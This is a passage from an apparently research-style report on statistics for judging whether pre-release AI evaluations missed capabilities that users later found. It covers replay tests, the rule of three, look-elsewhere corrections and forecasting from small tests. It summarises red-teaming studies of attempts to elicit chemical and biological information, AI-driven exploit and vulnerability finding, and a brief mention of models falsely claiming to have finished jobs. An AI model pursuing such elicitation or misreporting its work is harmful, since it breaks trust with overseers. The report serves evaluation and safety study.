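OpenAI's early releases had the same gap. On August 1, 2026, it announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, each costing less than $2,000. Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

On October 6 OpenAI released far more, from another internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 papers in 372 groups. If each group counts as one success, the success rate is about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as special cases, so the rate for full solutions alone is about 6%.

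This denominator counts problems, not attempts. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A success from a single prompt could still have followed several failed runs. If the model had one run at each problem, its average success rate per attempt was about 9%. If it had ten runs at each and OpenAI counted a problem as solved when any run succeeded, the average could have been anywhere from 0.9% to 9%, depending on how many runs succeeded on each solved problem.

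The compute figure needs similar care. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total is about 32 hours per result. The three-hour figure is also an average, and Leech and colleagues note that the largest result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure.

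OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Outsiders can't repeat the method for the others, and at the time they couldn't have run the model anyway, because OpenAI hadn't released it.

Checking went more slowly than it had for the Jacobian counterexample. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results (21%). Most of the rest were proofs of general statements, which someone has to read unless a computer can check them. As of October 10, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn the proofs in three other papers and 14 more had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes *Scientific American* as expecting mathematicians to need months to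 work through all the results. If an ordinary user had produced one of the longer proofs, probably few experts would have started reading it.

By October 29, 17 of the 68 conjectures on Epoch AI's list had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release. Astra had solved only two, but OpenAI's solutions came from a different model, so they don't show how well Epoch AI tested Astra. The three extra conjectures that Astra solved in later attempts are better evidence that Epoch AI had initially failed to get the best out of it, and finding those solutions took about ten times the original budget.

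## Correcting a discovery for the number of attempts

The argument's fourth premise is that competent evaluators would probably have seen nothing. To check this, someone has to run a replay test, which repeats the method behind the discovery many more times to measure its success rate. They then have to calculate how often evaluators with their own budget would have missed a capability with that rate.

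In a hypothetical case, evaluators test before release whether a model can break historical ciphers. In 500 attempts, it never produces a correct text. Two months after release, a user posts the solution to a coded letter from the 1650s that an archive had put online, and says the model deciphered it.

### Stating the task and bounding the attempts

The task is to recover the text of a letter of this length, in this kind of cipher, without the key. "Breaking historical ciphers" is too loose a description, because some ciphers are far harder than others. An attempt succeeds if at least 95% of the characters are right. Whoever runs the replay should settle both the task and the threshold in advance, because after many failures they may be tempted to count half-readable texts as successes.

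Once the task is stated, someone can use the evaluators' records to count how many of their 500 attempts were at that task. We assume for now that all of them were.

Nobody can count the users' attempts exactly, but rough bounds may be enough. Suppose people downloaded the letter 40,000 times before the solution appeared. If one download in ten led somebody to try this model on the letter three times, users made 12,000 attempts. If one in 100 did, they made 1,200.

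Investigators of drug side effects work with similarly poor counts, since many cases go unreported. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends calculating how likely the observed number of cases would be by chance, given how many people took the drug. Investigators then repeat the calculation with up to ten times as many cases. If the conclusion is the same with the lowest and highest counts, the exact count doesn't matter.

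### Running the replay

Each replay should use the same prompt, tools, limits and, above all, model as the user's success. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of known browser flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they re-ran the experiment. Replaying one of Opus 4.6's two successes on Mythos Preview would therefore make a rare event look routine.

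Every replay also has to start from the beginning of the conversation. Suppose the user's conversation began with a promising reply that the model gives once in 100 tries, and that the model finishes the job half the time after giving it. Replays that continue from the saved conversation would succeed 50% of the time, compared with 0.5% for replays from the beginning. At the lower rate, 500 attempts would all fail about 8% of the time.

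The prompt has to stay fixed too. If someone tries 20 versions of the user's prompt 100 times each, and every version has a true success rate of 1%, there is about an 80% chance that the best one will succeed at least 3% of the time. They can still choose a version this way if they then measure its success rate on a new set of runs.

In the cipher case the solution is now on the web, so the model must not be able to search for it. Testing the model on new letters in the same cipher avoids the problem, though the new letters may be easier or harder than the original.

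The replay rate excludes the original success, because a discovery is reported only after an attempt succeeds, whatever the success rate. If a method works once in 100,000 attempts, 100 replays will almost certainly all fail. Adding the original success would then give a rate of one in 101, or about 1%, which is roughly 1,000 times too high. Evaluators making 500 attempts would miss a 1% capability only 0.7% of the time, so missing it would look like a mistake on their part. At the true rate, they would miss it 99.5% of the time.

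### Reading the result

Suppose the replay succeeds 40 times in 100. The chance that 500 attempts at that rate all fail is so small that the evaluators cannot have been using the user's method.

The assumption about the evaluators' records now needs checking, because they may not have tried the task at all. All 500 attempts may have been at a different kind of cipher. In that case the untested-task explanation is right, and the 500 failures are irrelevant to the discovery. Or the evaluators may have tried letters like this one but simply asked the model to decipher them, whereas the user told it to write a program that searches for the key. Then the evaluators used a worse method, and under-elicitation becomes the leading explanation.

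Now suppose the replay succeeds twice in 10,000 attempts. At that rate, evaluators using exactly the same method would see no successes in 500 attempts about 90% of the time, so the difference in the number of attempts is enough to explain why they missed the capability. They may still have used a poor prompt, but the discovery isn't evidence that they did.

A rate estimated from only two successes is very uncertain, so it helps to repeat the calculation at both ends of a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method whose ranges contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

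| Replay result | 95% interval for the success rate | Chance that 500 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 40 in 100 | 30% to 50% | practically zero |
| 2 in 10 | 2.5% to 56% | at most 3 in a million |
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.02% to 0.7% | 3% to 89% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 0.002% to 0.07% | 70% to 99% |

Ten replays can be enough to rule out the volume explanation, because a method that works twice in ten tries is clearly not a rare fluke. Confirming the explanation takes thousands of replays. Two successes in 1,000 are too few to tell whether the evaluators were very unlucky or had little chance of seeing a success.

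### How hard the method was to find

A replay measures how often a method works once somebody has it, not how long people searched for it. The user whose prompt works 40 times in 100 may have typed the first thing that came to mind, or may have found the prompt after the public had tried 100,000 others.

Evaluators should probably have tried the prompt that revealed the capability if it was obvious, but a team with 500 attempts had little chance of finding a prompt that turns up once in 100,000 attempts.

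Evidence about the search has to come from elsewhere. The user may have kept the failed prompts. Several people may have found similar methods without seeing each other's, which would suggest that the method wasn't very rare. Or someone could give a new team the task and the evaluators' budget, without showing them the solution, and see whether they find a working method. One team is a small sample, but its result would be better evidence than the opinion of people who already know the solution, because the method will probably look obvious to them.

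### The rule of three

If none of the *n* patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, the drug may still cause it. By the rule of three, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the side effect's rate is about 3/*n*.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact version. The limit is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no cases, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

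p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

For the evaluators' 500 failures, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.6%. If the true rate were that high, a million attempts would produce about 6,000 successes. Evaluators can therefore truthfully report that a model failed at a task 500 times in a row, and thousands of users can later succeed with the same method.

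Drug regulators face a similar problem when a side effect turns up only after a drug is on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance is to assign the side effect's frequency with the rule of three, not from the rate at which people report it. This can make the side effect look more common than it is, because 3/*n* is an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower. Likewise, an evaluator's 0 in 500 is compatible with any rate from zero to 0.6%.

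The rule also assumes that the trial would have detected the side effect. When a trial reports that "no serious adverse effects were seen", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part, and for how long. For AI models, the limit of 0.6% applies only to the method the evaluators used, and a different prompt could elicit the capability every time.

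The limit for any one task is also much weaker if the 500 attempts were spread over different tasks. Suppose the evaluators tried 50 ciphers ten times each. The average success rate over the 50 still can't plausibly exceed 0.6%, but *n* is only ten for any one cipher, so the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26%.

Every replay may fail too. If 10,000 replays produce no success, the rate is at most about 0.03%, and evaluators would miss the capability at least 86% of the time. But if only 500 replays are made and all fail, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, and at that rate the evaluators would have had a 95% chance of seeing a success. If every replay fails, showing that the evaluators would have missed the capability at least 90% of the time takes about 28 times as many replays as they made attempts, or some 14,000 here. After that many failures, it would also be sensible to check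 whether the user's account of the method is complete and true.

### How many attempts luck would have needed

The number of public attempts is usually the least certain figure in the whole calculation, and it can help to work backwards. Once a replay has measured the success rate *p*, the number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of at least one success is

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

or about 3/*p* when *p* is small. This is the break-even count. Medical researchers use the same formula to decide how many patients to recruit. In *A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin*, the researchers wanted to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case of a reaction that they expected in 6% of patients, and the formula gave 48.4 patients.

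At the replay rate of 2 in 10,000, users would have needed about 15,000 attempts at the letter. Judging whether they could plausibly have made that many is easier than estimating how many they made. The upper estimate from the downloads, 12,000 attempts, is close to this break-even number and would give a 91% chance of at least one success. The lower estimate, 1,200 attempts, would give a 21% chance.

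So a count below 3/*p* doesn't rule out the volume explanation. With 0.3/*p* attempts, the chance of at least one success is still about 26%, though with 0.03/*p* it is only 3%. If people had downloaded the letter only 40 times and made 120 attempts, luck would be a poor explanation. More likely, the user did something the replay left out, such as correcting the model partway through.

The replay rate is also uncertain. The interval for two successes in 10,000 replays puts the break-even count between about 4,000 and 124,000, so running more replays may help more than improving the estimate of downloads.

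If the replay succeeds 40 times in 100, the break-even count is six. Anyone who knew the method could have made six attempts in an afternoon, so having many users could only have helped in finding the method.

### Many tasks searched at once

The calculation so far assumes that somebody chose the letter in advance, but it attracted attention because a user solved it. Other people were trying the model on other letters and on tasks unrelated to ciphers, and a success at any of them might have made the news.

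When particle physicists search for a new particle of unknown mass, they scan a range of masses for an excess of events above the background. A local p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an excess at least that large at one particular mass. If they scan enough masses, a large excess somewhere becomes likely even if there is no particle, which they call the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) explains how to convert a local p-value into a global one, the probability that chance alone would produce such an excess anywhere in the search. For *N* independent tests with a local p-value of *p*, the global p-value is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is also the probability of at least one success in *N* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*.

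If users try 10,000 tasks, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Multiplying the number of tasks by the chance of success on each gives 100%, which is the Bonferroni bound, an upper limit that holds even when the attempts are related.

The correction can be large. When the ATLAS experiment found the Higgs boson in 2012, the local p-value was 1.7 in a billion and the global one about 1.7 in 10 million. The ratio of the global to the local p-value, which Gross and Vitells (2010) call the trial factor in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, was about 100. Grosso and colleagues also describe a 1968 calculation by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps in its graphs every year. Noise alone should then have produced a 1-in-32,000 bump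 about three times a year, which helped explain why so many newly announced particles failed to reappear.

A correctly deciphered letter stays deciphered however many attempts it took, while a bump in the data can turn out to be noise. An AI success is like the letter, so correcting for the number of attempts affects how surprising the evaluators' failure is, but not whether the success was real.

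Suppose a replay finds a success rate of 1.8%. Evaluators who used that method 500 times would miss the capability only about once in 8,800 such tests. But if they had tested 10,000 separate tasks this way, and the model had a 1.8% success rate on every one, they would have had a 68% chance of missing at least one, and the public would have heard about the one they missed. Real evaluations are much smaller. For a suite of 226 tasks, the size of Irregular's, the chance is about 2.5%, so the correction would do little to excuse the evaluators. It would do even less if the model could do only a few of the tasks they tested.

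The tasks also have to be really different. A thousand letters in the same cipher are closer to one task than to 1,000. Physicists searching a range of masses have the same difficulty, because one fluctuation can produce an excess at several neighbouring masses. In one of Gross and Vitells's examples, the whole range amounted to between five and six independent searches.

It is also not obvious which attempts to count. Grosso and colleagues point out that a graduate student might count only the masses in one analysis, while the head of the laboratory might count every analysis at every experiment, which makes the same excess less impressive. They ask physicists to state which definition they used. Someone correcting an AI discovery could count all the letters in the archive, all the tasks the evaluators tested, or all the tests of all the models released that year, and should say which. If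 a critic had named the task before release as one the evaluators might get wrong, no correction would be needed.

A single success reveals little about how often a model would succeed if it tried the same target again. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and it took complete control of the program in ten cases. The model might succeed on those ten every time and never on the others, or it might have a small chance on many more targets and have happened to succeed on these ten. Finding out which would require more runs on the same targets.

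A replay mostly avoids the problem because the task and method are already fixed. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that repeating a search at an already specified location involves at most a small look-elsewhere effect. Grosso and colleagues add that the follow-up needs independent data, since otherwise the selection that picked out the result also affects the test. A replay rate should exclude the original success for the same reason.

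### Counting money or time instead

Comparing the number of attempts is fair only if the attempts are of similar size. Suppose the evaluators made 500 attempts at the letter at 40 cents each, or $200 in total, while the user's method has the model write and run programs for an hour, which costs $20. The evaluators could have made only ten attempts with that method for $200, and 500 would have cost $10,000.

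| Replay success rate | Chance that 500 attempts all fail | Chance that $200 of attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | practically zero | 0.6% |
| 5% | practically zero | 60% |
| 0.02% | 90% | 99.8% |

The choice of unit makes no difference to the conclusion at 40% or 0.02%, but it reverses the conclusion at 5%. If we match by attempts, the evaluators seem to have used an inferior method, but if we match by cost, they could have used the best method available and still have had a 60% chance of seeing nothing. Cost is the better basis for judging under-elicitation because the definition holds the budget fixed. The number of attempts is still the right unit for calculating how far luck can explain the users' success.

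A cost comparison is misleading if it leaves out the failed runs. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD, and one run that cost less than $50 found a serious flaw nobody had noticed for 27 years. But it was one of a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000, and they write that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". An evaluator with $500 could have paid for about 25 average runs, which would have given them about a 2.5% chance of finding the flaw if one run in 1,000 finds it. The $20,000 somewhat overstates the cost of finding the flaw, because the same runs produced several dozen other findings.

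The expense of a discovery includes people's time as well as computing. In Science Media Centre España's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, an expert objects that OpenAI's figure of around $2,000 leaves out the people and time that went into earlier failed attempts. In the cipher case, a week of a historian's time could easily cost more than all the evaluators' runs. Computing prices also fall, so a user who succeeds a year after release may have spent much less than the same attempt would have cost the evaluators. Counting tokens avoids the problem of changing prices but still leaves out the historian's time.

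Another possible limit is working time, which *FrontierMath Erdős* restricts along with spending. A time limit restricts sequential searches more than parallel ones. Evaluators with a week left before release can run 500 independent attempts in parallel, but they can't finish a month-long search in which each prompt depends on how the last one failed.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies cost matching to the claim that Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at finding software flaws. In May, after Anthropic had given selected organizations access to the model, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations was 262% above its 2025 level. Higher spending could explain this rise. The programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and if earlier models found flaws at a constant cost, spending about 3.6 times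 as much on them would have produced the same increase. Epoch AI concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

### A software flaw that o3 found in 8 runs out of 100

Reports of AI discoveries rarely include the number of runs. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025), by the security researcher Sean Heelan, is an exception. Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 on a Linux kernel flaw that he had already found by hand. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code containing the flaw, told it what type of flaw to look for, and ran the same request 100 times.

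The model found the flaw in 8 of the 100 runs. (Heelan's counts of the three possible outcomes add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off.) When he gave it about 12,000 lines, so that it had more irrelevant code to read, it found the flaw once in 100 runs. If those rates are about right, evaluators who used the same method would have missed the flaw this often:

| Evaluators' attempts | With 3,300 lines (8%) | With 12,000 lines (1%) |
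|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 99% |
| 16 | 26% | 85% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 37% |
| 500 | practically zero | 0.7% |

OpenAI made 16 attempts at each hacking challenge when it tested o3. Those challenges were a different task, so the comparison can't show whether OpenAI's testing was adequate. It does suggest that a reasonable budget can miss an ability that one person with a script, rather than millions of users, then finds in 100 runs. The 1% rate is very uncertain, though. One success in 100 runs gives an interval from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so 16 attempts would miss the flaw between 41% and nearly 100% of the time.

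Heelan also tried two of Anthropic's models on the shorter code. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. By the rule of three, Sonnet 3.5's true rate could still have been about 3%, the same as Sonnet 3.7's observed rate, so the result doesn't prove that Sonnet 3.5 was worse.

The discovery that made the post famous came from the runs on the longer code. While reading the other reports, Heelan found one describing a similar flaw that he hadn't known about. The look-elsewhere correction applies because he had been looking for a different flaw. One report in 100 runs is probably too high an estimate of how often o3 finds this one, because any of several unknown flaws might have turned up instead, and he would have written about whichever did. Measuring the rate would take new runs that count only this flaw, and his post doesn't include any.

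Heelan also got the 8% rate by including just enough of the program to expose a flaw whose location he already knew. An evaluator who didn't know the location would have had to work through the rest of the program in pieces of that size, spending the same effort on pieces without the flaw. Telling real flaws from false alarms also took expertise, since Heelan estimated the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

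### An open problem that Epoch AI tried again

In a case from 2026, users came closer to repeating an evaluation and finding something the evaluators had missed. FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes how Barreto and Price, the hobbyists who had worked on the Erdős problems, then got the same model to solve one of the FrontierMath problems, a conjecture from a 2019 paper.

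Epoch AI later finished a general set-up for testing models on these problems and gave several other models four attempts each. According to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved the problem twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once.

Four attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate, since two successes in four are compatible with any rate from 7% to 93%. None of these models was GPT-5.4 Pro itself, either. But because three other models solved the problem within four attempts, the first solution is very unlikely to have been a one-in-a-million accident. The models also used a general set-up that Epoch AI hadn't built for this problem, so solving it probably didn't require a rare prompt.

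Epoch AI may have been unlucky in a small number of attempts, or its earlier set-up may have been worse than the new one. Rerunning the evaluators' method, rather than the users', could show which. If GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem in ten of 20 new attempts with the old set-up, the original miss was bad luck. If it failed all 20 times, its success rate with that set-up would be at most about 14%, and the set-up would be the more likely cause, provided the same model did much better with the new one.

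## Forecasting results at public scale from small tests

Evaluators can run a replay test only after a discovery, but they can predict before release what a larger search would find. Such a forecast makes the volume explanation testable, because it includes a number that users' results can show to be wrong.

Suppose evaluators estimate from their own attempts that a million more attempts at a task would produce 0.2 successes, and that such estimates are rarely wrong by more than a factor of ten. If users then make a million attempts, one success would fit the forecast, but 400 would be 2,000 times higher than forecast. The number of attempts can't explain that gap, because the forecast was already for a million attempts. Either the evaluators used worse methods than the users, or they extrapolated badly.

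But if such forecasts are often wrong by a factor of 50, users' results could be ten times the forecast without the evaluators having made an unusual mistake. How strongly a surprising result suggests such a mistake therefore depends on how large the forecasting method's past errors have been.

### Extrapolating from the queries most likely to work

Jones and colleagues forecast whether a behaviour that never appeared in a small test will appear in a much larger deployment. They begin with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply shows the behaviour. A query that didn't produce the behaviour in one test might have a probability of one in 100 or one in a billion. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, researchers can calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. Otherwise they have to sample many replies and count how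 many show the behaviour.

They then look only at the highest probabilities, since a few queries usually account for much of the risk. In a sample of *n* queries, the highest probability is typically near the level that one query in *n* exceeds. A larger sample should contain a more effective query, and they forecast how much more effective it will be.

The forecasting method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly linearly as the score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest test scores and extends it.

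If the line holds, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same fraction. In this invented example, which uses base-10 logarithms, the fraction is two thirds:

| Number of queries | −log *p* for the most effective query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

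Evaluators with 1,000 queries can measure the first two rows but have to forecast the others. If they sampled one reply per query, they would almost certainly not see the behaviour. With 100,000 queries and one reply per query, the chance of seeing it at least once would be about one in ten, even though the query most likely to produce it does so only one time in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information from four 2024 versions of Claude. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of information. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what they would find among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared these forecasts with those from a simpler baseline. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so it extrapolates from typical queries instead of extreme ones.

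| | Tail extrapolation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the highest probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 (about 250) |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the chance of at least one occurrence | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 320) |

The third row comes from tests of 1,000 queries and deployments of up to 500,000, which the researchers simulated by reusing queries.

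Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Increasing the test size from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, while the baseline hardly improved.

A forecast that is too low makes an ordinary discovery look like evidence of bad testing, and the baseline was too low nearly three quarters of the time. A forecast that is too high can excuse evaluators who made a mistake.

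The test with 90,000 queries was 90 to 900 times larger than the tests used to make the forecasts. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and in their experiment on automated attacks, forecasts tended to overestimate by a larger margin the further they extrapolated.

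Later work doesn't test forecasts for deployments much larger than the test either. Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory to forecast risk on unseen queries, but they split 7,725 queries into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment, so the deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the method of Jones and colleagues outside language models, forecasting an agent's worst case from a small set of new tasks. It also trains agents to make their worst cases easier to forecast.

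A test with few queries can still need many attempts. When Jones and colleagues looked for any reply with useful information, instead of one specific sentence, their forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half. But they had to sample at least 100 replies per query, which comes to 100,000 replies for a test of 1,000 queries. Evaluators may be able to afford that many replies when each is a paragraph long, but not when each attempt is a long attack on a simulated network and their budget covers only ten.

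### Predicting how many tasks more attempts will solve

Kazdan and colleagues forecast pass@k when evaluators can make far fewer than *k* attempts at each task. A common approach is to estimate pass@k for small values of *k*, plot the estimates on logarithmic axes, and extend a straight line through them.

In the earlier example, where success rates follow Beta(0.5, 9.5) and average 5%, coverage is 5% after one attempt, 19% after five and 31% after ten. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the first ten values predicts that 100 attempts would solve 196% of the tasks, but the true figure is 71%. Kazdan and colleagues found that this method also predicted success rates above 100% on real data.

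Forecasts from small tests can go wrong partly because the share of tasks solved at least once cannot keep growing at its early pace. Even if the share left unsolved follows a power law, it may do so only after many attempts and fall at a different rate before then. Ordinary line fitting also treats the estimates for different numbers of attempts as independent and equally reliable, but they come from the same results and some are noisier than others.

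Kazdan and colleagues model the tasks instead of the curve. They assume that the success rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that the number of successes on each task then depends only on chance. This combination is the beta-binomial model. They choose the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, and the predicted share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts is

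B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. For α = 0.5 and β = 9.5, this equals the product of fractions in the earlier example.

They also give each new attempt to a task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of one with the fewest attempts. This puts more attempts into hard tasks, where telling a 1% success rate from a 0.01% one greatly changes a forecast for 1,000 attempts. Telling 25% from 75% hardly changes it, since the model will almost certainly solve both tasks.

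They tested this on existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem. They used an average of 1 to 100 attempts per problem to predict pass@k for *k* up to 1,000. Across models and datasets, their predictions came closest to the results in the full records.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* examines how much of such a forecast comes from the data and how much from the assumed Beta distribution. It uses some of the same records to ask what an evaluation with 16 or 64 attempts per task could establish about 1,000 attempts without assuming any particular distribution:

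| Tasks and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range compatible with 16 attempts per task | Range compatible with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| School-level word problems, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Competitive programming, Llama-3-70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

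The ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar tasks, so a real test with about 100 tasks would leave more uncertainty. In the second row, the highest compatible value is more than 2,600 times the lowest. Sixteen failures in a row barely help distinguish a success rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000, yet that difference largely determines whether 1,000 attempts will solve the task. Sixty-four attempts per task nearly determine the result in these four cases, though not for every possible set of tasks.

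The beta-binomial forecast did badly on the word problems. Even with 64 attempts per task, it predicted that only 0.001% of them would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, which is less than 1/85 of the lowest plausible value. One of the 127 problems had a success rate of 13 in 10,000, and all the others had rates above 20%. A smooth curve that fits the 126 easier problems assigns almost no probability to one that hard.

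This doesn't contradict the good results that Kazdan and colleagues report, because they measured errors in the share of tasks *solved*. The difference between solving 99.79% and 99.999% of tasks is negligible by that measure. It matters more to someone asking about the one remaining task, as people usually are after a discovery.

The method also assumes that attempts are independent and that a task's success rate stays fixed. Kazdan and colleagues say that this excludes attempts that build on earlier ones, such as repairing code after an error message. They had only 10,000 attempts per problem to check against, so they couldn't measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000. Developers may need forecasts for far more attempts.

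### Estimating the chance of something new

The methods so far need someone to name the task or behaviour in advance. Good–Turing estimation instead gives the chance that the next attempt will reveal something nobody has seen yet, whatever it is. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher and his colleagues, who used counts of rare species to learn about species missing from a sample, and to later work by I. J. Good. If *f*₁ is the number of species that appear exactly once among *n* animals, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about

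f₁ / n.

Suppose evaluators let a model make 1,000 attempts at a wide variety of tasks and sort the results into kinds, 30 of which appear exactly once. Any of the 1,000 attempts could have come last, and the last attempt reveals a new kind of result only if no other attempt produced that kind. That is true of 30 of the 1,000 attempts, so the next attempt has about a 3% chance of revealing a new kind of result.

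Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, applies this to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to software to find its bugs. Each input is an animal, and the way the software behaves in response is its species. If no input has exposed an error so far, *f*₁/*n* is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next one will, because an error would itself be something new. (For one named outcome that never appeared in 1,000 attempts, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.3%.)

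Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas used the same ratio to estimate defects that beta testers miss. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) tested such estimates by fuzzing six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on what earlier ones had found, which breaks the assumption of random sampling, but the estimates still became less biased and more precise as the number of inputs grew. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since users also learn from earlier attempts. However, the public differs from a team of evaluators much more than a fuzzer changes as it keeps running.

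Forecasting what many more attempts would reveal is harder than forecasting the next one. Böhme gives a formula that estimates the number of unseen kinds as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice. If *f*₂ is 10 in the example, the estimate is 45 unseen kinds. Another 1,000 attempts should reveal about 22 of them, and another 10,000 should reveal nearly all 45. After that, the formula predicts no further discoveries, even from a billion attempts. But *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes this type of estimate as a lower bound, so the formula supports a forecast of at least 45 new kinds but sets no upper limit.

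A classical formula, which *UCS* (2026) sets out, has no such ceiling but is very unstable. If users make *t* times as many further attempts as the evaluators made, it predicts

t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

new kinds. Suppose five kinds appeared three times and none appeared more often. For *t* = 1, the formula gives 25 new kinds. For *t* = 10, it gives 4,300, and if only four kinds had appeared three times it would give 3,300. One kind more or less has changed the forecast by 1,000. *UCS* reduces the problem by giving the later terms less weight, but no weighting can supply information that the sample lacks.

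The estimate also depends on what counts as a separate kind of capability. Recognizing that a photo was taken in Nepal and recognizing that one was taken in Texas could be two capabilities or one. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives an example with text in which a fine classification made nearly every item its own species, so the estimated chance of finding a new one stayed close to 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* also treats defining a species as a key step in applying the method to machine learning.

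*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) comes closest to this report's question because it estimates what a model could output but hasn't yet, such as theorems it has learned. It warns that the Good–Turing estimator has extremely high variance. Even a precise estimate would not distinguish trivial new outputs from dangerous ones. As Böhme points out for software, any guarantee also covers only the kinds of failure the testing tool can recognize.

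### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In their simulation, Williams and colleagues have a new model continue real conversations that users had with an earlier model, to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. An AI grader labels the replies, and the forecast for each behaviour is the share of replies that show it. In July 2026 they reported results from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including prohibited content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a job.

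Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a category's rate changed by at least half between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's usual tests of difficult prompts also cover, the simulation was right about 92% of such changes, while the tests were right about 54%.

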